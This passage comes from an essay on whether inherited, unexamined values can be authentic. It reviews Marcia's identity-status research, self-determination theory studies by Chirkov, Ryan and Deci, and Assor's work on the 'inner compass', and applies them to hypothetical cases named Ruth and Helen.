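The psychologist James Marcia's classification of young people bears directly on unchosen values. For *Development and Validation of Ego-Identity Status* (1966), he interviewed 86 male college students about their occupational plans and their religious and political beliefs to learn whether each had seriously considered alternatives and whether he was now committed. Marcia used "identity achievement" for students who had explored alternatives and then committed themselves, "moratorium" for those still exploring, and "diffusion" for those with no firm commitments. He used "foreclosure" for commitment without exploration, as when a student plans to be a dentist like his father and has never considered anything else.

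Foreclosed students in the study endorsed authoritarian values more than the others. Later researchers pooled nine studies with 861 participants and also found that people in foreclosure scored higher on authoritarianism than those in every other status. Yet people in foreclosure do not seem miserable. Early studies found them less anxious than people in moratorium. Eighteen studies of self-esteem gave no clear overall result, but on some measures people with commitments had higher self-esteem, whether or not they had explored first.

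These comparisons cannot show that failing to explore makes people authoritarian, because strict parents might both discourage exploration and teach respect for authority. Many of the participants were also university students, who commonly consider several careers. The results may not apply to someone like Ruth, who had no careers office to visit at nineteen.

If authenticity required exploration, many adults would lack it. *Identity status change during adolescence and young adulthood*, a meta-analysis, found that large proportions of the people studied had not reached identity achievement by young adulthood. *The Identity Status Continuum Revisited* treats foreclosure, which it calls closure, and achievement as the two relative endpoints of development. On that account, some people search for a while and then settle into closure, so closure need not be a stage that everyone should leave.

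More recent questionnaires also separate things that Marcia's interview combined. Schwartz, Beyers and colleagues, in *Examining the light and dark sides of emerging Adults' identity*, surveyed 9,034 students at 30 American universities, whose average age was just under twenty. They measured whether a student had made a commitment separately from whether she identified with it. They also distinguished exploring widely or deeply from ruminative exploration, in which a person worries over her options. Helen might have spent her two years reading and arguing, or lying awake worrying, and only the reading and arguing would be much to her credit.

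### Inherited practices and felt pressure

The American psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, who developed self-determination theory, instead distinguish acting willingly from acting under pressure, including internal pressure such as guilt or shame. Chirkov and Ryan (2001) explain that in this theory autonomy means volition, while independence means not relying on others. A teenager who lets her parents choose her school may therefore count as autonomous if she is glad to leave the choice to them. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2013) built their study, *Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents*, around this distinction between volition and independence.

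Valery Chirkov and colleagues tested the idea across cultures in *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence* (2003). They asked 559 people from South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States about various cultural practices and their motives for following them. In all four countries, people who followed the practices more willingly tended to report greater well-being. People had also internalised "horizontal" practices, in which they treat one another as equals, more fully than "vertical" ones, which involve rank. If this applied to Ruth's community, she might feel that helping a neighbour was more her own than standing when an elder came in, although she learned both at the same age.

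In *The Striving to Develop an Authentic Inner Compass*, the psychologist Avi Assor (2017) examines how parents affect a person's "inner compass", her sense of what she truly values. He thinks it is less likely to be authentic if her parents gave or withheld affection depending on whether she did as they wished. He also thinks it is more likely to be authentic if they listened to her, let her disagree, and lived by their own values with evident satisfaction. He measures this last practice with statements such as "My parents' actions match their beliefs."

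Assor reports that Italian high-school students who saw their parents practising religion in this way were more willing to practise it themselves. Their religion was a very clear case of an inherited commitment, but many of them apparently did not experience it as pressure. In Belgium, students who said their parents demonstrated their values, or encouraged them to examine their own, were more likely to feel they had an authentic compass, and this feeling predicted well-being.

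Most of these studies relied on what young people said about their parents, and those who are happy with their values may remember their upbringing more kindly. A study that followed Israelis aged eighteen and nineteen through year-long educational programmes provides somewhat better evidence. Exploration and commitment both increased more among those who thought their instructors encouraged reflection.

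Assor's idea of authenticity also includes a view about which values suit people. He counts close relationships and contributing to the community among the values that can most easily be authentic, and associates an unauthentic compass with wanting power, prestige or great wealth. A man who learned to love money from affectionate parents, and enjoys making it, might reasonably object that this value is authentic for him.

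Assor treats foreclosure as a typical case of an unauthentic compass, but a person can be foreclosed without having one if she takes over her parents' values without exploring alternatives and without feeling pressure. Ruth in variant A would tell Marcia's interviewer that she had never considered any other work, and he would classify her as foreclosed. She would tell Chirkov that she gets up because the old man is frightened, which sounds like willing action. Both researchers would be right. Their findings could show how she holds her devotion and how people like her tend to fare. Whether the devotion is her own in the philosophers' sense depends on whether owning a value requires examining it or only acting on it without pressure. Researchers would have to settle that before they could write a questionnaire to measure ownership.

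Questionnaires about a person's present attitudes would also miss anything she does not know about her past, such as the elders' deceit in variant D.
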